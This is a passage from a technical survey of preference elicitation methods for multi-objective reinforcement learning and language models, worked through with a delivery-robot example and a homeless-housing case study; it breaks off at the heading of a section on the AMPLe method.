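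Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a similar criticism of methods for collecting the comparisons used to train language models. Many of these methods borrow from classical experimental design. A D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region that probably contains the weights, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any one comparison. Both depend only on how uncertain each difference in utility is. But an estimate that A beats E by between 0.1 and 0.5 is imprecise and still settles their order, while an estimate that B minus C is between −0.02 and 0.03 is precise and leaves their order open. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each comparison's uncertainty by the size of the difference, which favours questions about near-ties. Their goal is to get every pair in the right order. Someone who needs only one policy can stop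 earlier, since the order of D and E doesn't matter once B has beaten both.

When two policies are nearly tied, a question about two extreme policies can be a better way to choose between them than a direct comparison, because people answer questions about near-ties unreliably. In the earlier example, with four equally likely weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and a Bradley–Terry sharpness of 10, the question "B or C?" gives 0.12 bits of information, while "A or E?" gives 0.63. An answer of "B" to the first question raises the probability that the weight is above 0.5 to 68%, while an answer of "A" to the second raises it to 88%. The extreme question is only better if utility is linear all the way to the extremes, which is a strong assumption. Asking about B and C has the advantage that even an answer of "I can't tell" concerns policies the company might use.

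### Preparing for the worst case

The other two rules need no probabilities. Worst-case utility is the lowest utility a policy could have, given the weights still possible. Worst-case regret is the most that the manager could lose by accepting the policy instead of the best one:

worst-case regret of x = max over w of [ max over y of u_w(y) − u_w(x) ]

where u_w is the utility function with weight w and y runs over all the available policies. The minimax regret rule selects the policy for which this number is smallest. For the robot, a policy's regret is always largest at one end of the range of weights, so only the two ends need checking.

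| Policy | Guaranteed utility, no answers | Worst-case regret, no answers | Guaranteed utility after "B over C" | Worst-case regret after "B over C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| F | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.665 | 0.21 |

Before the manager answers any questions, both rules select C. It loses 0.25 to E if the manager cares only about battery saving and 0.30 to A if the manager cares only about speed. If the manager prefers B to C, the weight on speed is at least 0.5, and A and B tie on worst-case regret. Each could lose up to 0.10 to the other, A at a weight of 0.5 and B at a weight of 1. Worst-case utility breaks the tie in favour of B, which guarantees 0.675. Asking the manager to choose between A and B then reduces worst-case regret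 to 0, whatever the answer. If the manager had preferred C to B, choosing among C, D and E would take one or two more questions.

After "B over C", the worst-case utility rule gives no reason to ask that second question. The weight might be exactly 0.5, where no policy has a utility above 0.675, and no answer consistent with that weight can raise the guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that questions never improve the worst-case guarantee if the company may use any mixture of the policies. For the robot, following B one day in eight and C on the others gives a utility of 0.675 at every weight, without asking the manager any questions.

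Worst-case utility also depends on where each scale starts. Suppose an engineer adds 0.5 to every policy's speed score. This changes no trade-offs or regrets, because every policy gains the same amount at a given weight. But D now has the highest guaranteed utility, at 0.85, instead of C.

Regret also behaves oddly, because it depends on policies nobody will choose. If the company deletes E, the worst-case regret of C stays at 0.30, but that of F drops from 0.36 to 0.26. The rule then selects F, which is not the best policy at any weight. I still expect regret to be better suited to choosing a policy, because it measures how much the manager could lose and further questions keep reducing it.

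### Following the current favourite

Evaluating every possible question takes a lot of computation when there are many policies. A common shortcut, the current solution strategy, asks the decision maker to choose between the policy with the lowest worst-case regret and the rival policy that would cause that regret. For the robot, the first question is C against A. A manager with a weight of 0.6 picks C, and the software then asks about D against B and B against C. This takes three questions instead of two, but the software doesn't have to examine all 15 pairs.

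Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the same idea to a person who can't state the rewards directly. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, with situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Their software starts with only a lower and an upper limit for the reward of each action in each situation. It then asks the person whether one of these rewards is at least some number. It can also phrase this question as a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

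Under one of Regan and Boutilier's rules, the next question is about the reward with the widest gap between its limits. The other rule also takes into account how often the current policy, or its strongest rival, would collect that reward. If no sensible route passes through the loading bay, the second rule skips questions about the bay's value. In their tests, they found near-optimal policies this way without needing precise values for all the rewards.

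Worst-case regret works badly with the Bradley–Terry model because no answer in that model rules out a weight completely. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) instead uses pairwise expected regret, which for x against y is the utility the person should expect to lose by getting x instead of y. The method selects the policy whose largest expected regret against any rival is smallest. With the four weights above and the answer "B over C", B could still lose 0.21 to E if the weight is 0.2. If we count only the weights at which the rival is better, B's largest expected regret is 0.03, against D, so the next question would be B against D.

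### The robust method and housing in Los Angeles

Vayanos and colleagues combine the choice of questions with the choice of a policy in a single optimisation problem. For K questions fixed in advance, the version based on worst-case utility is

max over questions, min over answers, max over policies x, min over u in U, of u · x

where u is the vector of weights and U contains every vector consistent with the answers. Read from left to right, the software picks the questions, a pessimist picks the least helpful answers, the software selects a policy, and the pessimist picks the least favourable weights. The other version replaces the last two steps with worst-case regret:

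min over x of max over u in U of [ max over x′ of u · x′ − u · x ]

The set U includes the shared error budget from their estimation method. If the noise in each utility has a standard deviation of σ, they set the budget to

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where p is the probability that the budget is large enough and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. For the robot, with σ = 0.02, two questions and p = 0.95, the budget is about 0.066. After "B over C" and "B over A", the weight could then be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91, and B's worst-case regret is 0.08. Without the error budget it would be 0.

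Fixing all the questions in advance suits paper questionnaires and studies that need to ask everyone the same thing. It is hard to compute, because the software needs a recommendation for every possible sequence of answers, and ten questions with two possible answers each have 1,024 sequences. Vayanos and colleagues start with a few sequences, find one for which the current plan does worse than calculated, add that sequence and solve again. Choosing ten questions this way took about two and a quarter hours on average. If the software can wait for each answer, Vayanos and colleagues choose each question as though it were the last, which takes less than a second.

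They tested the one-at-a-time version on 50 simulated people for each randomly generated set of options. They scaled guaranteed utility so that 0 is the guarantee with no questions and 1 is the guarantee with full knowledge of the weights. After ten questions, the robust method averaged 0.94, random questions averaged 0.70 and the best of four earlier methods averaged 0.73. This measure favours the robust method, which is designed to maximise guaranteed utility. On the true rank of the recommended option, which matters more to the person receiving it, the same earlier method was slightly ahead after ten questions, with an average rank of 4.0 against 4.3. In the worst cases, the robust method was clearly ahead, with an average rank of 13.9 against 19.4.

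The choice between utility and regret also affected the questions. In a separate comparison, questions chosen for utility gave a scaled worst-case utility of 0.84 and a scaled worst-case regret of 0.58. Questions chosen for regret gave a utility of 0.75 and a regret of 0.53 on the same measures.

Their main application is housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority coordinates a system that matches people with permanent supportive housing or short-term rental assistance. At the time, more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night, and about 22,800 homes had become available in the past year. The official guidance gives more support to people with higher vulnerability scores, on a scale from 0 to 17, but there are too few homes to follow it. One of the agency's committees found that Black and White people received housing at equal rates,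 but Black people returned to homelessness at twice the rate of White people.

The agency's policy-makers told the researchers that the matching system did not reflect their objectives and that working out their own values was a recurring problem. The researchers planned to ask them the software's questions but had not done so in the paper.

Vayanos and colleagues built the candidate policies from the records of 22,165 single adults in 16 local homelessness systems. Each of the 25 policies is a small decision tree that uses a person's survey answers to set their chance of receiving each kind of help. They scored every tree on 17 attributes. One is the share of people expected to have housing a year later, two measure how simple the tree is, and the other 14 concern fairness by race, gender and age. The records came from past allocations, not an experiment, so they had to estimate what would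 have happened under each tree. The estimates assume that the records include everything that influenced who received which kind of help.

They then simulated 50 decision makers with random weights. After seven questions, the software always recommended the best of the 25 policies if the answers contained no errors, and one of the best six if they did. That is impressive for 17 attributes, but the simulated people had exactly the kind of utility function the software assumes, and the simulation ignored the effort of reading 34 numbers per question. Johnston and colleagues later tried the method with real people, using decisions about hospital beds instead of housing.

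### Cutting and sieving

A few questions can be enough to choose from a fixed list of 25 policies, even if most of the weights are still known only roughly. Zilberstein and colleagues need the weights themselves because they plan to use them to train new policies. As the example of policy G showed, answers that settle the choice among today's policies may no longer be enough once the company trains another.

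The algorithm has two phases. In the first, it finds the analytic centre of the possible weights, constructs two outcome profiles that would be equally good at that point, and asks the decision maker which is better. The answer rules out the weights on one side of the centre, except those within any margin for error. The algorithm chooses the pair so that this cut crosses the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. This phase works quickly at first but can stall, and no one can predict how many questions it will need.

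The second phase provides a limit. It starts from the fact that if the squares of a profile's scores must add up to 1, the profile with the highest linear utility has scores in the same proportions as the weights. A manager with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would like (0.83, 0.55) best, since those scores are in the ratio of 6 to 4. So finding the person's favourite profile amounts to finding the weights.

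The software covers the space with a fine grid of profiles and removes any that can't be the favourite, given the answers from the first phase. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the remaining profiles.
2. Have the person rank the sample through pairwise comparisons.
3. Use that ranking to remove other profiles without asking about them.

The third step works for the robot's policies too. If the manager prefers B to C, then gaining 0.20 of speed is worth losing 0.20 of battery saving. Moving from D to B makes the same exchange 1.75 times over and adds another 0.10 of speed, while moving from E to B makes it 2.25 times over and adds another 0.30. The manager must therefore prefer B to both D and E and, by the same reasoning, to F. This one answer eliminates C, D, E and F, leaving A and B.

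With d objectives and a target error of ε, the expected number of questions in the second phase grows no faster than

d² log²(1/ε) × log(d log(1/ε))

The first phase adds a fixed number, which Zilberstein and colleagues set to 30 in their study. Doubling the number of objectives slightly more than quadruples the limit. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it can't be used to calculate the actual number of questions for a particular person. The limit is also well above the theoretical minimum, which grows in proportion to d log(1/ε).

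Simulations give a better idea of the numbers. Zilberstein and colleagues used six objectives, 20 random weight vectors for each target error and a maximum of 250 questions:

| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Random questions | Target not reached within 250 |
| Sieving alone | More than 100 for small target errors |
| Cutting alone | Up to about 50 |
| Cutting, then sieving | Fewer than cutting alone |
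| Attribute-wise binary search | Nearly the same as cutting, then sieving |

The combined method also needed fewer questions than minimax regret. The comparison is a little unfair, because minimax regret is normally used to find a good option rather than precise weights and had to be adapted.

Attribute-wise binary search, an earlier algorithm that needs close to the minimum number of questions, handled errors worst. When the simulated answers contained random errors, the combined method's estimates were about 30% closer to the true weights. With errors of up to 0.1 in the difference between two utilities, its estimates stayed within 0.35 of the true weights, on a scale where the weight vector has length 1. An error of 0.35 could still change which policy looks best. With only two objectives, it could move a weight of 0.6 to anywhere between about 0.42 and 0.81, a range that includes weights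 favoring each of C, B and A.

Errors are a particular problem for sieving because its inferences multiply them. If "B over C" could be wrong by 0.02, the conclusion that B beats E, which uses that exchange 2.25 times, could be wrong by 0.045. Zilberstein and colleagues show how to control this error by rejecting inferences that use the answers too many times. The software then removes fewer profiles per round, and the limit on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to hold.

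### Guarantees for a known decision process

Both approaches so far compare lists of scores. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) start from the decision process instead. They assume the software knows how every action affects the situation and the rewards, so it can compute the best policy for any weights. Only the person's weights are unknown. The person compares two policies and answers "indistinguishable" if their utilities differ by no more than ε.

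The method first computes the best policy for each single objective, and the person picks a favourite among them, which becomes the benchmark. Without further questions, the method then computes more policies whose value vectors point in directions that the earlier ones don't cover. The next step is to measure how many times as good as the benchmark each of these policies is. A direct comparison shows only which is better, so the method mixes the better policy with one that does nothing and is worth 0. It adjusts the proportions until the person has no preference between the mixture and the other policy. The resulting ratios give a set of linear equations for the weights.

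The robot's manager, whose weight is 0.6, prefers A (0.65) to E (0.44), so A is the benchmark. The software then asks the manager to choose between E and a mixture that gives A with some probability and otherwise nothing. The manager picks E when that probability is 0.5, the mixture at 0.75, and E again at 0.625. At 0.6875, the manager can't distinguish the two if ε is 0.01. Solving 0.6875 × u(A) = u(E) gives a weight of 0.595, so the software selects B. This takes five questions instead of two, but it gives the company a close estimate of the weight.

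With k objectives, Shao and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε). They also limit the regret of the resulting policy. Their basic version has a limit proportional to

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3)

where d is the number of independent directions among the value vectors, at most k. A second version ignores directions in which no policy has much value, and its limit is proportional to k^(13/6) × ε^(1/3). With 11 objectives and d = 11, the factor in front of ε^(1/3) is about nine billion in the first version and 180 in the second. The second version needs a cut-off that depends on ε, which the software can estimate by checking how much it can dilute the benchmark before the person notices. In both versions, halving the limit requires the person to notice differences eight times smaller. Whether a better method could avoid this is an open question.

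The proof requires a policy that scores 0 on every objective. An idle robot doesn't qualify, because it saves its whole battery. The company would have to describe an imaginary robot that is as slow as possible and wastes power, then ask the manager to consider a lottery between that robot and A. Few managers would find this easier than choosing between B and C.

Shao and colleagues make policies easier to compare by representing each one as a short list of recorded runs, each with a probability attached. They prove that k + 1 runs are always enough to reproduce a policy's value vector exactly, and they give an efficient method for finding them. In their example, one route to the airport takes 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. For the robot, three recorded days would be enough. Such a list can include a rare crash that a random sample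 of runs would probably miss.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. Vayanos and colleagues say that preference surveys usually have around ten, to avoid tiring people, and in the transplant study the people who gave up did so after about eight questions. With a fixed limit, the manager knows how long the session will take. But the worst-case regret may still be large when the software reaches the limit, so the software should report it with its recommendation.

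A regret bound links the number of questions to the quality of the choice. The standard rule, given in *RIGA* (2023), is to keep asking until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0, the selected option is certain to be the person's favourite, provided that the answers are correct and the utility function has the assumed form. A tolerance of 0.10 would let the robot's software stop after the answer "B over C". It could then select either A or B, and for a manager with a weight of 0.6 the actual regret would be 0.06 or 0.

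Someone has to set the tolerance, but most managers won't know what 0.10 of utility means. At a weight of 0.5, it is equivalent to 0.20 of speed, which the software could express in minutes per delivery. The tolerance also has to allow for mistakes. If each answer may be wrong by 0.02, the answers of a manager whose weight is near 0.5 can't rule out a loss of 0.02 between B and C, so software with a tolerance below 0.02 might never stop.

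Zilberstein and colleagues stop asking questions when the remaining region of weights is small enough. This makes sense if the weights will guide future training, but with a fixed list of policies it can mean asking many more questions after the choice is settled.

The last option is to let the person decide when to stop. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) describes a loop that ends when the expert is satisfied with a proposed solution or only one solution is left. The traffic experts in Amsterdam stopped this way. People can be satisfied too early, especially if they haven't seen what else is possible, so the software should show the leading policy next to its strongest alternative before they finish.

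Satisfaction can also reveal an error that the regret bound doesn't. The manager with thresholds of 0.70 for speed and 0.55 for battery saving has no use for A, B or C and might answer questions about them almost at random. If the manager happened to answer "B over C" and "B over A", the software would report a worst-case regret of 0 and select a robot that can't finish its shift. The manager would notice this from B's battery score, and should be able to reject B and keep answering questions even when the bound is 0.

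## Asking questions while the policies are still being trained

So far the company has trained its policies first and asked about them afterwards. That is practical with two objectives, because a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 contains only 11 weight vectors. With six objectives it contains 3,003, and most of them lead to compromises that the manager would reject immediately. If the company asks questions during training, it can stop training policies for those weights early.

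The manager also sees what is achievable before settling on a preference. Li and Guo (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add that offering too many finished policies makes the choice noisier.

The computer trains some policies for a while, shows the decision maker the best ones so far and asks a question. It uses the answer to decide what to train next, then repeats the process. Each answer matters more than it does with a fixed set of finished policies, because a wrong one can keep the best policy from ever being trained. With a fixed set, the decision maker can still go back to the best policy after a wrong answer.

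### Early versions

Hayes and colleagues trace the idea to a 2011 proposal by Peter Vamplew and others. The user names a target, such as 0.74 for speed and 0.61 for battery saving, and the system switches between a few basic policies to bring its average result as close to the target as possible. For the delivery robot, this would produce the mixture of B and C from the first section. The user can move the target at any time and the system adapts immediately. Zeng (2025) reports in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* that this approach needs a lot of memory and can fail to find an optimal policy for someone who strongly favours one objective.

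In 2017, Diederik Roijers and others applied the loop to multi-armed bandits, which are tasks that repeat the same choice in an unchanging situation. Their method, interactive Thompson sampling, learns both what each option delivers and what the user wants. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for every unknown quantity, acts as though those values were correct, and then updates its probabilities with the result. In the interactive version, the unknowns include the user's weights, which it learns from pairwise comparisons. Suppose the scores of the robot's policies were already known. With no answers from the manager, the software might draw a weight of 0.8 one morning and try A, then draw 0.3 the next morning and try D. Once the manager's answers suggest a weight near 0.6, it will choose B almost every time. According to Zeng, the method assumes linear utility. Zeng mentions no test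 with real users.

### Narrowing the search around a favourite

Zeng's own method, from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, asks the user to pick a favourite from the current policies. It starts with a population of policies, each with its own weights, and trains them for a while without asking anything, because barely trained policies behave too erratically for an answer to mean much. After that, the user picks a favourite in every round, and the software sets a minimum for each objective slightly below the favourite's score:

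minimum = z − δ√|z|

where z is the score and δ is a small number that leaves some room for exploration. Only policies that meet every minimum can go on to further training. The user can still pick an older policy outside these limits, and so can change their mind.

Suppose the manager picks the half-trained delivery robot's policy at (0.55, 0.45). With δ = 0.1, the minimums are about 0.48 for speed and 0.38 for battery saving. The remaining region contains B, C and F, but not A, D or E.

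Zeng compared this method with the same training system without questions. One task was HalfCheetah, the running robot. The other was a car that has to climb out of a valley, with objectives for time and fuel. The simulated user had a target and always picked the policy closest to it. Each cell in the table gives the number of runs that reached the target and the average number of training steps, in millions. The averages include runs that reached the step limit, which was 5 million for the car and 7.5 million for HalfCheetah.

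| Task | Target | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Balanced | 5 of 5 (2.4) | 5 of 5 (2.0) |
| Car | Short time | 5 of 5 (2.9) | 0 of 5 |
| Car | Low fuel use | 5 of 5 (1.6) | 3 of 5 (3.1) |
| HalfCheetah | Balanced | 3 of 5 (3.8) | 5 of 5 (1.7) |
| HalfCheetah | High speed | 1 of 5 (6.2) | 4 of 5 (2.7) |
| HalfCheetah | Low effort | 5 of 5 (3.1) | 1 of 5 (6.5) |

Questions helped with three of the four targets that leaned towards one objective, because the system spent no time on the opposite end of the front. They didn't help with balanced targets. According to Zeng, training can reach a balanced policy from several directions, for example by learning to be fast and then learning to save fuel, and the limits close off those routes.

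The main danger is that the search gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. This happened with the high-speed target for HalfCheetah, where the simulated user picked the same policy round after round. A real person might have noticed the lack of progress and tried something else, so the simulation may exaggerate the problem. In another test, one run ended with no policies because none met the minimums. Zeng suggests loosening the limits automatically when progress stalls.

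A person's final preference can also be a poor guide early in training. A user who wants the car to save fuel will favour policies that hardly press the accelerator, but a car that never learns to reach the top keeps driving and burns more fuel in the end. It may be better to let every policy learn the basic task first, even if that lengthens the warm-up.

Zeng also tried asking the decision maker after training, using an established method to pick a policy from the finished set. Neither approach was consistently better. For HalfCheetah with equal weights, the policies chosen after training generally dominated those from the interactive method.

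All the users were simulated, because Zeng considered it impractical to keep a person at the screen for whole training runs. The interactive runs in the table averaged between 11 and 79 minutes on a university computing cluster. A manager could answer a few questions over an hour while doing other work, but would probably not stay for a training run that lasts days.

### Creating new policies to suit the person

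*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PASTEL, a system that creates new policies to match its current estimate of what the user wants. Its policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple tests. Each tree is scored on its reward, depth, number of leaves, and whether it uses a particular input or action. A user can therefore give up some performance for a tree that is easier to read. Utility is linear in the four scores.

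PASTEL keeps three estimates of the user's weights. In each round it first removes the dominated trees, since a choice between a good tree and one that is worse in every way reveals nothing about trade-offs. It then asks the user to compare two of the remaining trees and adjusts each estimate:

new θ = θ + α(o − P)(f − f′)

Here θ is the list of estimated weights, f and f′ are the scores of the two trees, and α is the step size. o is 1 if the user picks the first tree and 0 otherwise, and P is the estimated probability that the user would pick the first tree. The weights barely change when the user's choice had a high estimated probability, and they change more the lower that probability was.

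Next, an evolutionary search runs separately for each estimate. It uses trees with high estimated utility as parents. It swaps branches between them, changes tests at random, and rebuilds or removes branches. New undominated trees join the set for the next question. After the last question, the method recommends a tree by a vote across the three estimates.

For each pair of trees, the software works out what each estimate would become after either answer and measures the angle between the two results. It asks about the pair with the largest average angle across the estimates. This favours trees with very different scores but nearly equal estimated utility. For the delivery robot, with both weights at 0.5 and a step size of 1, the cosine of the angle is 0.92 for B and C and 0.22 for A and E. A smaller cosine means a larger angle, so the software would ask about A and E.

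Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL with 20 questions on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and with 40 on PotholeWorld, where a car changes lanes to avoid potholes. They simulated 35 users for each task, one for every way of dividing the weight among the four scores in steps of 0.25. A result of 1 means that the recommended tree was as good for that user as the best one a direct search could find, and 0 means that it was as bad as the worst. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed:

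| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then new trees | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| Dominated trees kept | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random questions | 0.971 | 0.988 |

The 0.716 result is the best evidence for asking questions during training. The early PotholeWorld trees poorly represented what was possible, so all 40 questions the user answered were about mediocre options. On CartPole, the early trees were good enough that asking all the questions first did no harm.

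This version did worse on PotholeWorld than the one that created no new trees, which is odd because both asked about the same initial set. The estimated weights were probably good enough to choose among existing trees but not to guide a search for new ones. An evolutionary search favors trees that score highest under the estimated weights, including trees that score highly only because the weights are wrong. The invented policy G raised the same concern for the delivery robot.

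The question rule performed almost the same as random questions. When there are few attributes, training good candidates may be a better use of effort than choosing the perfect pair.

Milani and colleagues also report that PASTEL is robust to noisy answers, but their test doesn't support this well. They raised β, the sharpness in the Bradley–Terry model, from 10 to 50 and described the higher values as harder, even though a higher β makes the answers more reliable in their formula.

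Milani and colleagues chose not to recruit real people at this stage, partly because studies can burden participants without much benefit to the research. A session of 20 questions took about five minutes of computing, so a test with real users would be easy to run. But the large neural networks that control most robots take far longer to train, so using them would lengthen the wait between questions.

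### When the objectives have no reward functions

These systems can all measure every objective. The delivery company can measure speed and battery use, but the manager may also want the robot to move considerately around pedestrians, and nobody has a formula for that. The system then has to learn both the objective and how much it matters.

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) starts with recordings of experts and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer, for each expert, a reward function that would explain their behaviour. It then trains a policy using the average of the weights that are still plausible, asks the decision maker which of two runs the policy produced in training is better, updates the probabilities of the weights with the Bradley–Terry model, and repeats. For each question, MORAL picks the pair of runs that would rule out the most weights even if the person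 gave the less informative answer.

In one test, a simulated agent had 75 steps to rescue six lost people from a burning room and fight the fire. Firefighting had an ordinary reward, but the agent had to use 50 demonstrations to learn the value of rescuing people. After 10 questions, it reliably saved everyone but spent less time on the fire than it could have. After 25 questions, it closely matched the intended trade-off.

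A second test combined delivering packages with helping people and cleaning up. Its simulated answers were less realistic because they depended only on the proportions of the three tasks. If all three mattered equally, the simulated person would prefer a run with one delivery, one person helped and one tile cleaned to a run with five deliveries, four people helped and four tiles cleaned. No sensible manager would agree, so this test shows that the method can reproduce a given mixture of tasks, not that anyone would be satisfied with the result. Peschl and colleagues simulated all the demonstrations and answers in both tests.

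Learning the objectives once and then fixing them is also risky. In a later comparison in *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), MORAL's results on the one-legged Hopper robot peaked partway through training and then declined. *LEMUR* attributes the decline to the fixed reward functions, which become unreliable once the policy reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

### Learning objectives from comparisons alone

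*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) uses no demonstrations. Its method shows a teacher two short recordings and a weight vector. For example, the teacher might judge which recording is better if speed counts for 70% and considerate movement for 30%. A neural network learns from these answers to predict a list of rewards for each action. It is fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, using the weighted total of the predicted rewards as each recording's utility. Ordinary multi-objective training then uses the predicted rewards in place of real ones. The teacher keeps answering as the policies improve, and the software regularly updates the rewards attached to old experience.

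Mu and colleagues prove that answers under every weight vector are enough to find every policy that is best under some linear utility. They also prove that answers about each objective separately are enough to find the whole Pareto front, including policies like F. Finally, they prove that if the learned rewards agree perfectly with the teacher, the policy that maximises them is the one the teacher wants. This last result follows almost directly from the definition of perfect agreement and doesn't establish how many answers are needed to reach such agreement.

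The proofs assume that the teacher's answers never contradict each other or change over time, that a true reward function exists, and that a small change in the weights doesn't change the best policy. Taken literally, the last condition fails for the delivery robot at w = 0.5, because B is best just above that weight and C is best just below it. This is a minor problem, since a fine enough grid of weights would still find all five policies.

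A more serious assumption is that the teacher can compare any two recordings under any weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) object in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that this requires people to put numbers on each objective and combine them in their heads. The method also leaves the manager's main problem unsolved, because it produces policies for every weight vector and someone still has to find out which weights the manager has.

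Training requires far more feedback than one person could give. Each round uses 300 pairs of recordings, each judged under 10 weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 judgements. People in the magazine-cover study took 2.8 seconds per pairwise choice. At that rate, one round would take over two hours, and training uses many rounds.

A synthetic teacher, a program with access to the true rewards, gave all the answers in the experiments. Training on the learned rewards worked about as well as training on the true ones in a six-objective task and in Deep Sea Treasure, but produced a less complete front in a task with rare rewards. It worked better than training on the true rewards in energy storage and motorway driving. The teacher's answers can't contain more information than the true rewards they came from, so the learned rewards were probably easier to train on. Siddique and colleagues (2026),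 in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also used synthetic teachers, but gave them flaws such as short-sightedness.

### What comparisons can't recover

Drago and colleagues ask what a system can learn if the person never sees any weights. The person watches two recordings and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable because each is better in some way. Each answer gets a score:

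- **First better:** S/2
- **Second better:** −S/2
- **Equal:** α
- **Incomparable:** γ√d × spread + β

For each of the d objectives, the model subtracts the second recording's utility from the first's. S is the sum of these differences, and the spread is their standard deviation. The numbers α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. To get the probability of an answer, the model divides the exponential of that answer's score by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores.

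Suppose the manager's utilities are ten times the robot's scores, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. B and C differ by 2 on each objective, in opposite directions, and the model gives a 78% chance of "incomparable" and a 13% chance of "equal". C and a policy at (0.66, 0.69) differ by only 0.1, and the chances are 20% for "incomparable" and 46% for "equal". So the model distinguishes conflict from indifference, as Flanigan and Si's model does.

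Even unlimited data may not reveal the objectives behind the answers. Drago and colleagues prove that this depends on the number of objectives. With one objective, the answers determine all the differences in utility. With two, they determine the objectives except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives predict exactly the same answers.

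This is because the model uses only the sum and the spread. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) both add up to 0 and have the same spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both, even though the first has small losses on two objectives and the second has a large loss on only one. Rotating all the utilities in this way gives a new set of objectives that fits every answer as well as the original.

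This matters less for one decision maker than it might seem, because the answers always determine the sum, and if the manager cares about that sum, a policy trained on it is the best one. The separate objectives matter when the manager wants to see the trade-offs or changes their mind. For three objectives, Drago and colleagues can guarantee undominated policies only for weights fairly close to equal. With more extreme weights, the system may train a policy that another one beats on every true objective, although they prove a limit on how much better the other policy can be.

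Part of the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from comparisons themselves. If someone said "incomparable" exactly when the objectives disagreed, the boundary between that answer and a clear preference would reveal each objective separately. People are unlikely to apply the rule so strictly. In the kidney studies by McElfresh and colleagues, participants declined to choose for several reasons, while this theory covers only conflict between objectives. Drago and colleagues illustrate their results in a small grid world, without human participants.

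Adikari and colleagues' system, LEMUR, avoids the ambiguity by learning a separate reward function from each of several teachers while it trains a set of policies that balance those rewards. On HalfCheetah, 260 answers from each simulated teacher were enough to train adequate policies, though results improved with up to 5,200.

They also ran a small test with real people, in which members of the research team acted as two teachers. One preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under half an hour. A policy trained only on the first teacher's answers took long, bounding strides. One trained only on the second's stayed low and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a policy in between. This shows that people can give enough answers to train a simulated robot. But the teachers knew the method and were given written instructions about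 what to prefer, so the test doesn't show that the system can discover a trade-off that someone can't express.

One manager could act as both teachers, first judging which robot looks more considerate and later judging which trade-off is better. At the same pace, the manager would spend about half an hour on each objective that has no formula before answering the first question about trade-offs. The delivery company can already measure speed and battery use, so the manager would need to spend this time only on behaviour around pedestrians.

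## Fitting a language model to one user's trade-offs with a few questions

People want several things from a language model, such as answers that are helpful, harmless and short, and these qualities can conflict, just as a robot's speed can conflict with saving battery. The policy here is the language model, which produces text in response to each prompt. Few of these objectives have a formula, but the user doesn't have to teach each one to the system. Developers train other models, called reward models, to score responses for a quality such as helpfulness, or they have a large language model grade responses against a written description. Both methods are inexpensive enough for the software to score thousands of responses, so the user only has to answer questions about trade-offs.

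With a language model, a candidate can be a whole model steered towards particular weights or a single response to one prompt. A model can quickly write 20 responses, and the user can compare two of them by reading. But one response is a sample of the policy's behaviour rather than its average. Someone who picks the shorter of two recipes may still want a long explanation of a rental contract.

### Acting on an estimate

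The simplest way to use an estimate of the user's weights is to generate a pool of responses, score them and show the one with the highest weighted total. This needs no training, but the result can't be better than the best response in the pool, and every new prompt needs a new pool.

The weights can also go into the prompt. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a model on prompts that begin with a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and reward each response using those weights. One model can then serve every user. Training it took about nine hours on a graphics processor, a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

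Merging starts with one model per objective. The rewarded soups method averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights, for example 0.8 times the harmless model's parameters plus 0.2 times the helpful model's. The models must share an architecture and a starting point. The merged model gets no training of its own, so it may not be the best model for those weights. A related method instead averages the models' predictions for each next word, which requires running all of them at once.

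Finally, developers can train the model further on the user's choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, using a fixed copy of the model as a reference. Unlike picking from a pool, this changes how the model answers every prompt, but it usually requires far more comparisons than estimating a few weights.

### AMPLe: estimating weights that carry over between prompts

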